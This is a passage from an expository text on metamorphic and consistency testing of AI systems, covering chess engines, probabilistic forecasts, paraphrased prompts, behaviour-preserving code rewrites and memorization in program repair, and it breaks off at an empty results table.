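The claim that the method produces no false positives follows from how Valentin and colleagues define correctness. They assume one correct function per task and count any other output as an error, so when two programs disagree, at least one must be wrong. But on an inexact task, which permits more than one output, two correct programs can disagree. A reference program would not expose this false alarm, because it also returns only one of the permitted outputs. The claim also requires valid inputs. Altering a list without changing its type can still leave it empty, and a task that asks for the largest element may not specify what to return for an empty list.

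### Chess engines that play better than people

Fluri and colleagues applied the same logic to systems whose individual answers people cannot judge. People can often still check the conditions P and Q of a metamorphic relation. Fluri and colleagues mainly use relations that hold without exception, so that every violation is a real error, and accept that these relations will miss many errors.

Their main example is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays far better than any human. It rates a position between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win, from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. Nobody can say whether 0.3 is the right rating for a complicated position, but Fluri and colleagues found four relations between ratings that even a beginner can follow:

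- **Forced move:** If a player has only one legal move, making it does not change the likely result. The rating should keep its size and switch sign, because it is now the opponent's turn.
- **Board transformation:** Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle, since only pawns and castling depend on direction.
- **Position mirroring:** Giving White's set-up to Black and Black's to White produces an equivalent position.
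- **Recommended move:** The rating assumes that both players choose their best moves, so making the engine's recommended move should leave it almost unchanged, apart from the switch in sign.

The recommended-move relation is only approximate. Uncertainty falls as a game progresses, so even a good engine's rating may shift slightly, by about 1/N when N single moves remain. Fluri and colleagues do not count these small shifts as failures. A large shift indicates an error, but the error may be in the choice of move rather than in either rating.

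They tested board transformations on 200,000 artificial positions without pawns and each of the other relations on 400,000 positions from master-level games. Leela examined 400 possible continuations, or search nodes, per position. The table shows how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Relation | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
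| Board transformation | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

The figures for board transformations are not directly comparable with the others, because Fluri and colleagues compared each artificial position with seven rotated or reflected versions and recorded the largest difference. Large failures were rare, but rotating or reflecting a position changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Its estimate fell to 0% after that move, which let White force checkmate.

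The disagreement inequality has a counterpart for ratings. If two ratings of equivalent positions differ by d, at least one is off by d/2 or more. A difference of 0.5, for example, means that at least one is off by 0.25 or more. Agreement does not show that ratings are accurate either, since an engine that rated every position 0 would pass all four tests.

More search made Leela more consistent but did not eliminate the failures. When Fluri and colleagues increased the number of search nodes from 400 to 3,200, recommended-move failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the difference. They also tested Stockfish, another very strong engine, and found failures of all four relations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a later replication of metamorphic tests on Stockfish, in which deeper searches made the engine much more consistent. For each position, the differences disappeared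 beyond a certain depth.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare errors. Fluri and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the positions with the largest rating differences, combines them and makes small random changes. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling when Leela used 1,600 search nodes. Its failure rate does not apply to ordinary play, because the algorithm selects for difficult positions. Likewise, the minimum error rate from the disagreement inequality holds only for the distribution the tester drew the inputs from.

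### Consistent forecasts and accurate forecasts

Forecasts also have no answer key until the event happens. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 about future events and checked whether the forecasts were consistent with each other, counting a violation as large if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 11% of cases, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to a total more than 0.2 away from 1. In 59%, it had large violations of Bayes' rule, which links the probabilities of two events to the probability of each given the other. When a prompt told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question as well, large violations of the first kind fell to 3%, but those of Bayes' rule rose to 69%.

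Newer models are still inconsistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns and calculated the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against their answers. In one example, a model gave a 40% chance to one range of returns and 38.33% to the neighbouring range, which add up to 78.33%, but gave 81.67% to the two ranges combined. A gambler who bets on each separate range and against the combined one is certain to make about 1.1 cents per dollar staked. The true probabilities of the two ranges add up to that of the combined range, so at least one of the three forecasts must be off by at least 1.1 percentage points.

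In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026) prove a similar lower bound on error for models that predict missing entries in a table. In one test, they asked such a model for the probability of each quality rating for a wine of unknown colour. They also asked for the probabilities if the wine were red and if it were white, and averaged these, weighted by the model's own probabilities for the two colours. The two results should have been the same but differed widely. Every model they tested was inconsistent in this way on every dataset.

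Repeating a question would not have revealed most of the inconsistencies that Andrews and Sarkar found. GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of their models, gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, yet its answers to different questions contradicted one another. When they asked it about all 14 events in one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared. This sensitivity to how questions are asked may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested events correctly.

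Consistency and accuracy tend to go together across models. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between them, measuring accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found that the strength of the link depends on which consistency rule is tested. Violations of a rule about conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Better models may be better at both, so these figures do not show that a more consistent forecast is more likely to be right.

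Some perfectly consistent forecasters are useless. Andrews and Sarkar describe one that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything passes several of their checks. When they adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the targeted relations, but neither accuracy nor consistency on other relations reliably improved. Training for accuracy seems to have broader benefits. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also made the forecasts more consistent, without targeting consistency.

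Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing contradictory forecasts from a GPT-5.1 system with web search. Asking a language model to reconcile them, without further training, removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set of numbers also removed every contradiction and improved the score by 3%. The largest improvement in Brier score, 9.3%, came from a model trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before revising them. It left some contradictions in place, reducing the three measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. Without access to the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

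## Restating the problem in other words

The easiest way to make a follow-up task is to reword the source task. A tester can paraphrase the description, translate it into another language, change its letter case or write it out twice, and the correct answer should stay the same. The same relation works for almost any task because rewording takes no knowledge of the subject, whereas finding the shortest-path relations took some knowledge of graphs.

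A rewording is sound only if it leaves the task unchanged. Since a task is a set of permitted input-output pairs, the source task S and the follow-up task S′ must contain exactly the same pairs:

S = S′.

If the task is also exact, any difference between the two programs' outputs on a valid input proves that at least one of them is wrong, but two correct programs may differ on an inexact task.

A paraphrase can break the condition by dropping a few words. Suppose a description specifies "the maximum value at any time" in a series of measurements, meaning the highest value so far at each step. For the series 1, 3, 2, 5, the correct output is 1, 3, 3, 5. If the paraphrase includes only "the maximum value", the correct output is 5. The two programs give different outputs, although each is correct for its prompt.

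Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, describe a real case. The original task was to remove all elements of a list "that occur more than once", which turns 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 3, 4. GPT-4 paraphrased this as eliminating "any duplicate integers". Most people would take that to mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4.

Other rewordings can also change the task. The German word "Billion" means a million million, so using it to translate the English "billion" makes a limit a thousand times larger. Changing the letter case is harmless in most sentences, but Python treats "total" and "Total" as different names, and changing "Yes" to "YES" in the prompt can change what a program must print. The tester therefore has to leave names and quoted strings alone.

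### Metamorphic prompt testing

Wang and Zhu use paraphrases to check a single program, which they call the target program. Their method, metamorphic prompt testing, has five steps:

1. Ask the model for several paraphrases of the task description. The function's name, its parameters and any sample inputs and outputs stay the same, so that all the programs accept the same inputs.
2. Ask the model for the target program, using the original prompt, and for one more program per paraphrase.
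3. Generate test inputs with a fuzzer, a tool that alters inputs at random and keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code. Wang and Zhu used 20 inputs per task.
4. Run all the programs on these inputs, and mark each paraphrase program whose output differs from the target's on at least one of them.
5. Flag the target as wrong if more than half of the paraphrase programs have a mark.

For a target p₀, paraphrase programs p₁, …, pₘ and a set X of test inputs, the method flags p₀ if

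#{ j : pⱼ(x) ≠ p₀(x) for some x in X } > m/2,

where # stands for the number of programs that meet the condition.

Wang and Zhu require a majority so that a single bad paraphrase does not get a correct program marked as wrong. The rule is based on a guess that when the target program disagrees with most of the paraphrase programs, the target is wrong. The paraphrase programs do not have to agree with each other, so three that give three different wrong answers are enough to outvote a correct target.

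The choice of inputs also limits what the method can find. The fuzzer looks for inputs that reach every part of the target program. If the target lacks a branch for a special case, such as an empty list, nothing directs the fuzzer to that case and it may never try it.

Wang and Zhu tested the method on the 164 HumanEval tasks with a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. According to the benchmark's tests, 24 of GPT-4's programs were wrong and 140 were correct. With five paraphrases per task, the method flagged 30 programs. Of these, 18 were wrong (75% of all the wrong programs) and 12 were correct (a false-positive rate of 8.6%). Of the 134 programs the method did not flag, 128 (95.5%) were correct, compared with 85.4% of all 164 programs.

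The table compares this version of the method with four others. Wang and Zhu report percentages, which the table converts into numbers of programs.

| Version | Wrong programs flagged (of 24) | Correct programs flagged (of 140) |
|---|---|---|
| Three paraphrases | 14 | 9 |
| Five paraphrases | 18 | 12 |
| Seven paraphrases | 18 | 16 |
| Original prompt five more times | 14 | 10 |
| Five paraphrases, flag any difference | 20 | 31 |

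The last two rows are less certain than the others because Wang and Zhu's percentages for them are slightly inconsistent. The precision and accuracy figures imply 13 detected errors instead of 14 for the repeated prompt, and 18 instead of 20 for the strictest rule. If 18 is right, flagging every difference caught no additional errors and produced 19 more false positives.

Repeating the original prompt found about three quarters as many errors as paraphrasing it. Paraphrasing probably helps, but the evidence is a difference of four or five programs. Its detection rate is also imprecise, because finding 18 of only 24 errors is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 88%.

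Wang and Zhu examined the failures and found that the missed errors came mainly from paraphrases that were too similar. One task asks how many positive integers with n digits start or end with 1. The paraphrases replaced "total quantity" with "total amount" and "total number" but changed almost nothing else, and all the programs made the same mistake. Correlated errors are likely on this task because a programmer can easily forget that 11 both starts and ends with 1 and count it twice, and replacing "quantity" with a synonym doesn't make the overlap easier to notice.

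Wang and Zhu explain the false positives in a similar way: the paraphrases differed from the original but resembled each other, so a mistake in one program tended to recur in the rest and form a majority. They give the task about repeated elements as an example, but the programs written from those paraphrases may have correctly solved a task that the paraphrase had changed, in which case the fault lay in step 1. Other false positives may have come from real errors in the paraphrase programs, which led the majority rule to flag the target. Wang and Zhu count a flagged target as a false positive if it was correct, whereas a false alarm in the strict sense requires all the programs to be correct.

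In a later version of the study, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026, the method detected 70.6% of GPT-4o's errors, with a false-positive rate of 6.1%. The HumanEval benchmark dates from 2021, and its problems and solutions have been public ever since, so newer models have probably seen them in training. The tasks are also too easy. Claude 4 Opus has a 6% error rate on them, which leaves few errors for any method to detect. These results don't show how well paraphrasing works on the larger programs that people now request.

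### Letter case and duplicated prompts

Chan, Keung and Yang (2025), in *Effectiveness of symmetric metamorphic relations on validating the stability of code generation*, tested seven relations of this kind, which they call symmetric, on ten code-generating models, using two public datasets. Two of the models were public and eight were private, the kind companies prefer when they do not want to expose their secrets to an outside provider.

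Five of the models, four private and one public, never violated the letter-case relation. Chan and colleagues still list changing letter case, duplicating the prompt and paraphrasing it as the three relations that best explained the models' instability. They also used the datasets' answers to separate correct stable predictions from wrong ones.

Translating a prompt into another human language changes every word but leaves the problem the same. Agreement between programs written from the original and translated prompts adds little evidence that either program is correct.

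### Rewording the input of language tasks

Paraphrase is also a common relation for tasks whose inputs and outputs are text. Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers for relations used to test language systems. In the 44 papers that spelled out their relations, they found 191 distinct ones for 24 kinds of task. Most require the two outputs to be equivalent. The next largest group requires the outputs to differ, for example after the tester adds a negation.

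They implemented 36 of these relations in a tool called LLMORPH and applied them to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating the sentiment of a text and identifying how two things mentioned in a text are related. This produced the roughly 560,000 tests of GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2 mentioned earlier. Unlike Wang and Zhu, they changed only the text the model had to work on, not the instructions. Hermes 2, one of the models under test, also wrote the paraphrases and other complex transformations.

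On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests. The rate ranged from 12% for answering questions to 32% for identifying relationships. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of the three models, at 14%. Rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The table shows some of the relations that should leave the answer unchanged.

| Change to the input | Tests | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11,206 | 10% |
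| Capitalization | 23,256 | 10% |
| Active to passive voice or the reverse | 20,243 | 15% |
| Translation into another language and back | 23,262 | 16% |
| Paraphrase | 23,262 | 17% |
| Synonyms | 24,175 | 19% |

In the first row, which serves as a control, the tool sent the same input twice, and the model's answers still failed to match in 10% of tests. Changing capitalization had no visible effect beyond that, and ordinary variation between answers may account for more than half of the 17% for paraphrases. The comparison is rough because the mix of tasks differed. Identifying relationships, the task with the most violations, made up about 19% of the unchanged-input tests and 9% of the paraphrase tests, so 10% is probably somewhat too high as a baseline for paraphrasing.

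Paraphrasing exposed less than a quarter of the wrong answers. According to the datasets' labels, the answer to the original input was wrong in 31% of the paraphrase tests. These were the 7% of tests where the answer to the paraphrase differed and the 24% where it was equivalent.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), a separate description of the tool, reports false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The researchers attribute most of the false alarms to the limits of metamorphic testing for natural language in general, since older language systems had similar rates. Using a language model to write the follow-up inputs did not solve the problem.

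Ambiguity makes some cases hard to classify. In one paraphrase test, GPT-4 had to judge whether a text about a man playing implied that he was performing. It answered "neutral" for the original and "entailment" for the paraphrase. Cho and colleagues consider "neutral" correct because he could be playing at home, but a less strict reader might accept both answers.

Another of their examples pairs a passage that says "the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" with a question about which geological features are formed by glaciers. GPT-4o answered "unknown", then "cirque" after the tool added some spaces. The instructions told the model to use only the passage, which doesn't mention what glaciers form, so the second answer violates them. Glaciers do carve cirques, so a tester who forgot the instruction would see two defensible answers and record a false alarm.

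### Separating repetition from rewording

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) names the two effects that the first row of the table helps to separate. Sampling stability is how little a model's choices vary when the same prompt is run again, and perturbation stability is how little they vary when irrelevant details of the prompt change. Psychologists make the same distinction for questionnaires, between test-retest and parallel-forms reliability.

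A tester can measure the two effects separately by sampling several answers to each wording. Let P(y) be the probability that the original wording produces the output y, and Q(y) the probability for the reworded version. For generated code, y can stand for a class of semantically equivalent programs. The probabilities of disagreement are then

- two answers to the original: 1 − Σ P(y)²
- two answers to the reworded version: 1 − Σ Q(y)²
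- one answer to each: 1 − Σ P(y)Q(y)

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

½ Σ (P(y) − Q(y))².

This is the part of the disagreement that comes from the wording. It is never negative, and it is zero only if both wordings produce every output with the same probability.

The earlier model gives the distance from a to c as 2 in 90% of its answers and as 6 in the rest, so two answers disagree 18% of the time. If a paraphrase lowers the share of 2s to 70%, two answers to the paraphrase disagree 42% of the time, and an answer to the original disagrees with an answer to the paraphrase 34% of the time. The average of 18% and 42% is 30%, so the change in wording accounts for only 4 of the 34 percentage points.

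The distinction matters when a tester is deciding whether to paraphrase a prompt or just repeat it. Paraphrasing is more useful when some of the new wordings avoid a mistake that the original produces every time.

The effect of repeating an identical prompt varies widely between settings. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) ran small open models twice on each of 6,596 wordings of 902 school mathematics questions, always selecting the most probable token. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed from right to wrong or the reverse. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote code for 17 engineering simulation tasks, attempting each five times from the same prompt. Its estimated chance of success was 96.5% for at least one of three attempts and 77.1% for all three, a gap that did not come from rewording.

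### Humanity's First Exam

The leading models of late 2026 are still inconsistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from several companies on 544 simple prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic.

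The main score requires consistency, because a model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The test is not metamorphic, however, because every prompt has an answer key and the correct answers within a family can differ. Its variations also go well beyond paraphrase.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their family scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in four attempts was enough, all five reached 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score. Faisal reports 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model.

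Astra's mistakes must have been concentrated in a small number of families. It answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If each of the 16 answers in a family had the same independent chance of being right, Astra would have passed about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶), but it passed 92.4%.

The family score does not separate the effects of repetition and variation. A model fails a family whether it always misses the same one of the four prompts or gets only one of its 16 answers wrong. Kelly and colleagues define a second score over four attempts at a single prompt, which isolates the effect of repetition.

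The failures also had less to do with language than the format might suggest. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 79 of the 136 families include images. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning before the answer helped much less with these than with text and symbols.

The scores also don't give an error rate for everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote the original questions in May and June 2026 and kept one only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted questions on which a wrong answer would look absurd. People found the questions easy but not trivial. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the single-attempt scores of the five best models.

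## Rewriting code without changing what it does

Many language-model tasks include code, such as predicting a program's output, repairing a bug or resolving an issue that a user has reported in a large software project. A tester can keep the request the same and rewrite the code, for example by renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Because programming languages have exact rules, it is much easier to say precisely when such a rewrite preserves the program's behavior than when a paraphrase preserves meaning.

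*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls a rewrite T semantics-preserving if a program P and its rewritten version T(P) behave alike on every input. Both must return the same value or raise the same exception (Python's term for a runtime error) and have the same visible effects, such as the files they write. If one halts, the other must too.

This definition is stricter than semantic equivalence, which compares only outputs on valid inputs. One rewrite in *HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026) adds a statement that prints the word "log". This changes what the program displays, but Rabbi and Yang consider it harmless because their tests check only return values. Whether a rewrite is sound therefore depends on what counts as output for the task.

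### Comparing the two answers

If the task is to predict a program's output on an input x, the model's answers for the original program P and the rewritten program T(P) must be identical, because P(x) and T(P)(x) are the same value. The rewrite only has to preserve behaviour on x, which the tester can check by running both programs.

Repairs are harder to compare, because a patch for the rewritten program usually doesn't fit the original. Let m(P) be the program that results from applying the model's patch to P. If the rewrite changes nothing that other code relies on, and the repair is an exact task, the relation is

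m(T(P)) ≡ m(P),

where ≡ stands for semantic equivalence. In practice, researchers run the same tests on both repaired programs. That fails if the rewrite has renamed a function that the tests call, because they will look for the old name. The tester then has to map the repaired program back through the rewrite, so that the relation becomes

T⁻¹(m(T(P))) ≡ m(P).

Renaming a function breaks any test that calls it by its old name, unless the name is mapped back or the test is updated. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reversible dictionary to translate the names in everything the model sees and every command it sends. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the new function names into the tests. A rewritten loop needs no mapping back, because the tests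 don't depend on how the loop is written. Chen and colleagues leave such rewrites in the final patch.

A rewrite of buggy code must also preserve the bug, or it may solve the task by accident. Chen and colleagues keep a rewritten project only if the tests that exposed the bug still fail and the tests that passed before still pass.

### When a rewrite is sound

The table gives a condition for each common kind of rewrite and a case in which breaking it changes the program's behaviour.

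| Rewrite | Condition | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Every reference changes too, the new name is free, and no outside code uses the old one | The call `area(width=2, height=3)` fails after the parameter `width` gets a new name |
| Inserting dead code | The new code has no effect, and the program does not inspect its own structure | A function that returns `locals()`, its own local variables, returns one more after an unused assignment |
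| Swapping operands | The operator is commutative for these types, and the order of evaluation does not matter | `"ab" + "cd"` gives "abcd", but `"cd" + "ab"` gives "cdab" |
| Rewriting a conditional | Each branch runs in exactly the same cases as before | `not (x > 0)` and `x <= 0` differ if x is the special value "not a number", for which both comparisons are false |
| Rewriting a loop | The same steps run in the same order, with the same exits | A `for` loop becomes an endless `while` loop if a `continue` statement skips the line that increases the counter |

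Swapping can also fail because Python evaluates `and` from left to right and stops as soon as the result is certain. When n is 0, the condition `n != 0 and total / n > 5` is safe because Python never reaches the division, but swapping the two halves makes the program crash. Order also matters when expressions have side effects. If `read() - read()` takes two numbers from a file, evaluating the second call first changes the sign of the result.

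A tester can safely swap the two numbers in a single addition, but reordering a longer sum can change the result because of rounding. In 64-bit floating point, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1.

Adding code that never runs can still change what a program does. In Python, assigning to a name anywhere in a function makes that name local to the whole function. If a function reads a global variable called `rate`, inserting `if False: rate = 0` into the function makes it crash.

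The definition from Mahmud and colleagues requires both programs to halt but not to run equally fast, so an equivalent rewrite may exceed a task's time limit. For example, if the limit is two seconds and the original program takes 1.9, a slightly slower rewrite may fail despite computing the right values.

Mahmud and colleagues wrote 14 rewrites for Python and found that the hard part was handling the conditions under which each one preserves behavior. A single rewritten project contains thousands of changes, so even a rare case in which a rule is unsound will eventually occur. Their tool therefore skips any place where it cannot establish the condition from the code. Python programs usually don't declare types, so the tool tries to infer them before swapping the operands of an addition and skips the swap if the result is unclear. It never swaps the operands of `and` or `or`, and it renames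 only local variables, with exceptions such as those the function passes as arguments.

Some studies are less careful about preserving what the code does. Rabbi and Yang illustrate one of their rewrites by putting a Java statement inside a block that catches exceptions and ignores them, which hides errors that the original program would have reported. The corresponding rewrite from Mahmud and colleagues raises the exception again.

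### Testing the rewrites

Researchers usually check soundness by differential testing, running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing the results. Mahmud and colleagues did this with three open-source Python projects: SymPy (symbolic mathematics, 12,994 tests), sqlfluff (a checker for database queries, 10,060 tests) and xarray (labelled arrays, 19,917 tests). They applied one rewrite at a time wherever its conditions held, ran all of each project's tests and compared each result with the original. None of the 14 rewrites changed the outcome of any test.

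They point out that this evidence is limited by the tests' coverage and does not prove equivalence. If no test runs a rewritten line, the tests can't reveal a change in its behavior. In their experiments with agents, they combined three rewrites per project but did not rerun the tests on these combinations. They argue that a chain of sound rewrites is itself sound. This is true if each rewrite is sound for every program, including programs that other rewrites have already changed, but tests on three unmodified projects can't establish that.

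Chen and colleagues ran the official tests on every project whose code they had reordered or rewritten, and had people inspect 100 samples of each kind of change. A formal proof of equivalence would cover every input, but is hard to obtain for a whole project.

A tester might also ask a language model whether a rewrite preserves a program's behaviour. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) measures how well five models judge this. It starts from 418 short programs in the MBPP benchmark and applies one to five changes to each. Five kinds of change preserve behaviour, such as renaming a variable, and four alter it, such as swapping plus and minus. Each program whose behaviour is altered contains exactly one behaviour-altering change.

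A failed test proves that two programs differ, so the "not equivalent" labels are certain. The "equivalent" labels depend on the design of the rewrites and on passing the MBPP tests. Saghatchian and colleagues also discarded changes that made the tests exceed a time limit. From the resulting 67,658 program pairs, they selected 4,500 and set three tasks: decide whether a pair is equivalent, identify the change that altered the behaviour, and list all the changes in a valid order.

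| Model | Equivalent or not | Altering change | All changes in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.7% | 93.5% | 26.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2% | 97.1% | 39.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.7% | 54.4% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 22.7% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.5% | 61.1% | 20.0% |

Mistral-Small usually detected that two programs differed but often identified the wrong change. GPT-4.1-nano labeled almost every pair as different, so it classified 99% of the non-equivalent pairs correctly but only 12% of the equivalent ones. Step-by-step reasoning mattered a great deal. Without it, and without a worked example, Qwen3's accuracy on the first task fell from 98% for single changes to 79% for five.

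The best models' near-perfect scores on SCRBench are weak evidence that the models are useful for checking soundness, because a short list of tests could catch every behavior-altering change in the benchmark. Testers need help with the rare cases that tests miss, such as a keyword argument in a distant file, and SCRBench contains none of these.

### Three explanations for a drop in accuracy

Most studies of rewritten code use benchmarks with known answers, so they can measure accuracy as well as consistency. If accuracy falls after a sound rewrite, the model may have memorized the published code or its solution, or it may rely on familiar names and patterns rather than the code's logic. The rewritten task may also be harder, as a program full of misleading names would be for a human programmer.

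The best control for memorization is to apply the same rewrites to code that appeared after the model's training. The part of the drop that is specific to old code is

(accuracy on old code − accuracy on rewritten old code) − (accuracy on new code − accuracy on rewritten new code).

If this is zero, memorization is probably not the cause, as long as the old and new tasks are otherwise similar. To tell poor understanding from a harder task, the tester needs an independent measure of difficulty, such as how often skilled programmers solve each version and how long they take. The tester also has to repeat the unmodified task, because a model's success varies from one attempt to the next.

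### Predicting output

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked 14 models to predict the output of small Python functions from the CRUXEval benchmark. They rewrote the functions by swapping operands and blocks, exchanging loop types and inserting dead code. In a separate test, they replaced the identifiers with common names from popular Python projects, usually unrelated to the function. They ran each rewritten function only on its original input, which is enough for this task. They also tried ten new inputs for most of the original functions.

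| Model | Original | Rewritten code | Renamed code | Original code, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6% | 57.9% | 66.1% | 65.1% |

The new inputs control for memorized answers because the benchmark does not contain their outputs. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well on them as on the original inputs, so an inability to recall published answers is unlikely to explain their lower scores on rewritten code.

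GPT-5.2's score fell about 20 points on the new inputs with the code unchanged, which fits memorization. But its score also fell to 76.2% on the original code and inputs when Spiess and colleagues changed only the instructions, asking it to pay attention to types and possible exceptions. They traced about four points of a related drop to exceptions that the model wrongly predicted, and could not explain the rest. If new instructions alone can lower the score by 23 points, a similar drop after a rewrite is poor evidence that the model misunderstood the code. Testing newly written functions several times with each set of instructions would help separate the effects.

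### Repairing bugs

De Koning and colleagues compared an old collection of Java bugs with a newer one. Defects4J contains 854 bugs from well-known projects, and its fixes have been public for years. GitBug-Java contains 199 bugs from January to October 2023. The researchers chose nine rewrites that people had rated as natural, such as using a synonym for a variable name, and tested seven models that are now old. Each model made ten attempts at each version of a bug. An attempt succeeded if at least one of its patches passed all the tests.

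On Defects4J, every model did worse after the rewrites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell from 77.3% to 72.4%, GPT-4o's from 65.9% to 61.9% and Llama 3.1's from 35.1% to 19.1%. On GitBug-Java, Claude and GPT-4o did slightly better after the rewrites, while GPT-4o mini's success rate fell from 55.3% to 46.7%. None of the GitBug-Java changes was statistically significant.

Memorization would produce this pattern, but GitBug-Java is a weak control. The models had repaired only 37, 17 and 15 of its bugs, and GPT-4o mini's drop was larger there than on Defects4J. The models may also have seen GitBug-Java in training, since De Koning and colleagues date the end of the models' training data to October or November 2023, after the last GitBug-Java bug.

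The way they selected bugs also exaggerates the drops. They included a bug only if the model had repaired the original version at least once in ten attempts, which favors bugs it repaired by luck over equally difficult ones it happened to miss. Suppose a model repairs some bugs in 6% of attempts, whether or not the code has been rewritten. Among those with at least one success in ten, the average observed rate will be 0.06 / (1 − 0.94¹⁰), or 13%. On a fresh set of attempts, it will return to 6%. StarCoder2, the weakest model, fell from 13.9% to 6.1%, so this effect alone could explain nearly its whole drop. The effect is much smaller for Claude, which repaired most of its selected bugs reliably. Comparing results on the rewritten versions with a second set of attempts on the originals would remove the bias.

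De Koning and colleagues also looked for memorization using negative log-likelihood, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. A low value suggests that the model was trained on the text. In the more familiar half of the bugs, greater familiarity went with larger drops. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.40 for the four open models, though StarCoder2's was not statistically significant. Conventional code also gets a low value, even if the model was never trained on it, and it may be easier to repair, which leaves more room for a drop. For three of the four models, the drops grew again for the least familiar code, which memorization cannot explain.

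Some evidence suggests that readability matters. The rewrite most consistently linked to failures of Claude and GPT-4o turned a flat chain of conditions into nested ones, which many programmers would also find harder to follow. According to Zheng and colleagues, an earlier study of program repair, MT-LAPR, found that models were more robust on more readable code.

Rabbi and Yang tested five older models, variants of PLBART and CodeT5 that other researchers had trained to repair code. Their benchmark has 1,450 rewritten versions of short Java programs with bugs inserted by hand. Renaming one local variable cut the share of repaired bugs by 50% to 57%. For the base version of CodeT5, the share fell from 24.8% to 12.3%. But renaming one parameter, with new names chosen by the same method, changed the results by only −6% to +5%.

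Rabbi and Yang suggest that the models rely heavily on patterns in variable names, but they don't explain the contrast with parameters. Faulty rewrites are another possible explanation. A simple way to check is to apply the known human fix to every rewritten program and run the tests. If the fix failed, the rewrite would be at fault, and no model could fairly be expected to pass.

### Resolving issues in whole projects

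Chen and colleagues studied agents, which are models that can run commands and edit files. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from public Python projects. They gave the models parts of each issue's description without access to the code. Every model tested showed signs of memorization, such as producing the names of the affected files, on more than 65% of the issues, and produced details of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%.

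They then changed each task in four ways: rewording the issue, renaming files and identifiers throughout the project, reordering the definitions within files, and rewriting the code near the bug. Renaming was consistent, so if `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`, "Query" would also become "Ledger" in other names. The table shows how much each change reduced the share of resolved issues, in percentage points.

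| Model | Original | Rewording | Renaming | Reordering | Rewriting | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
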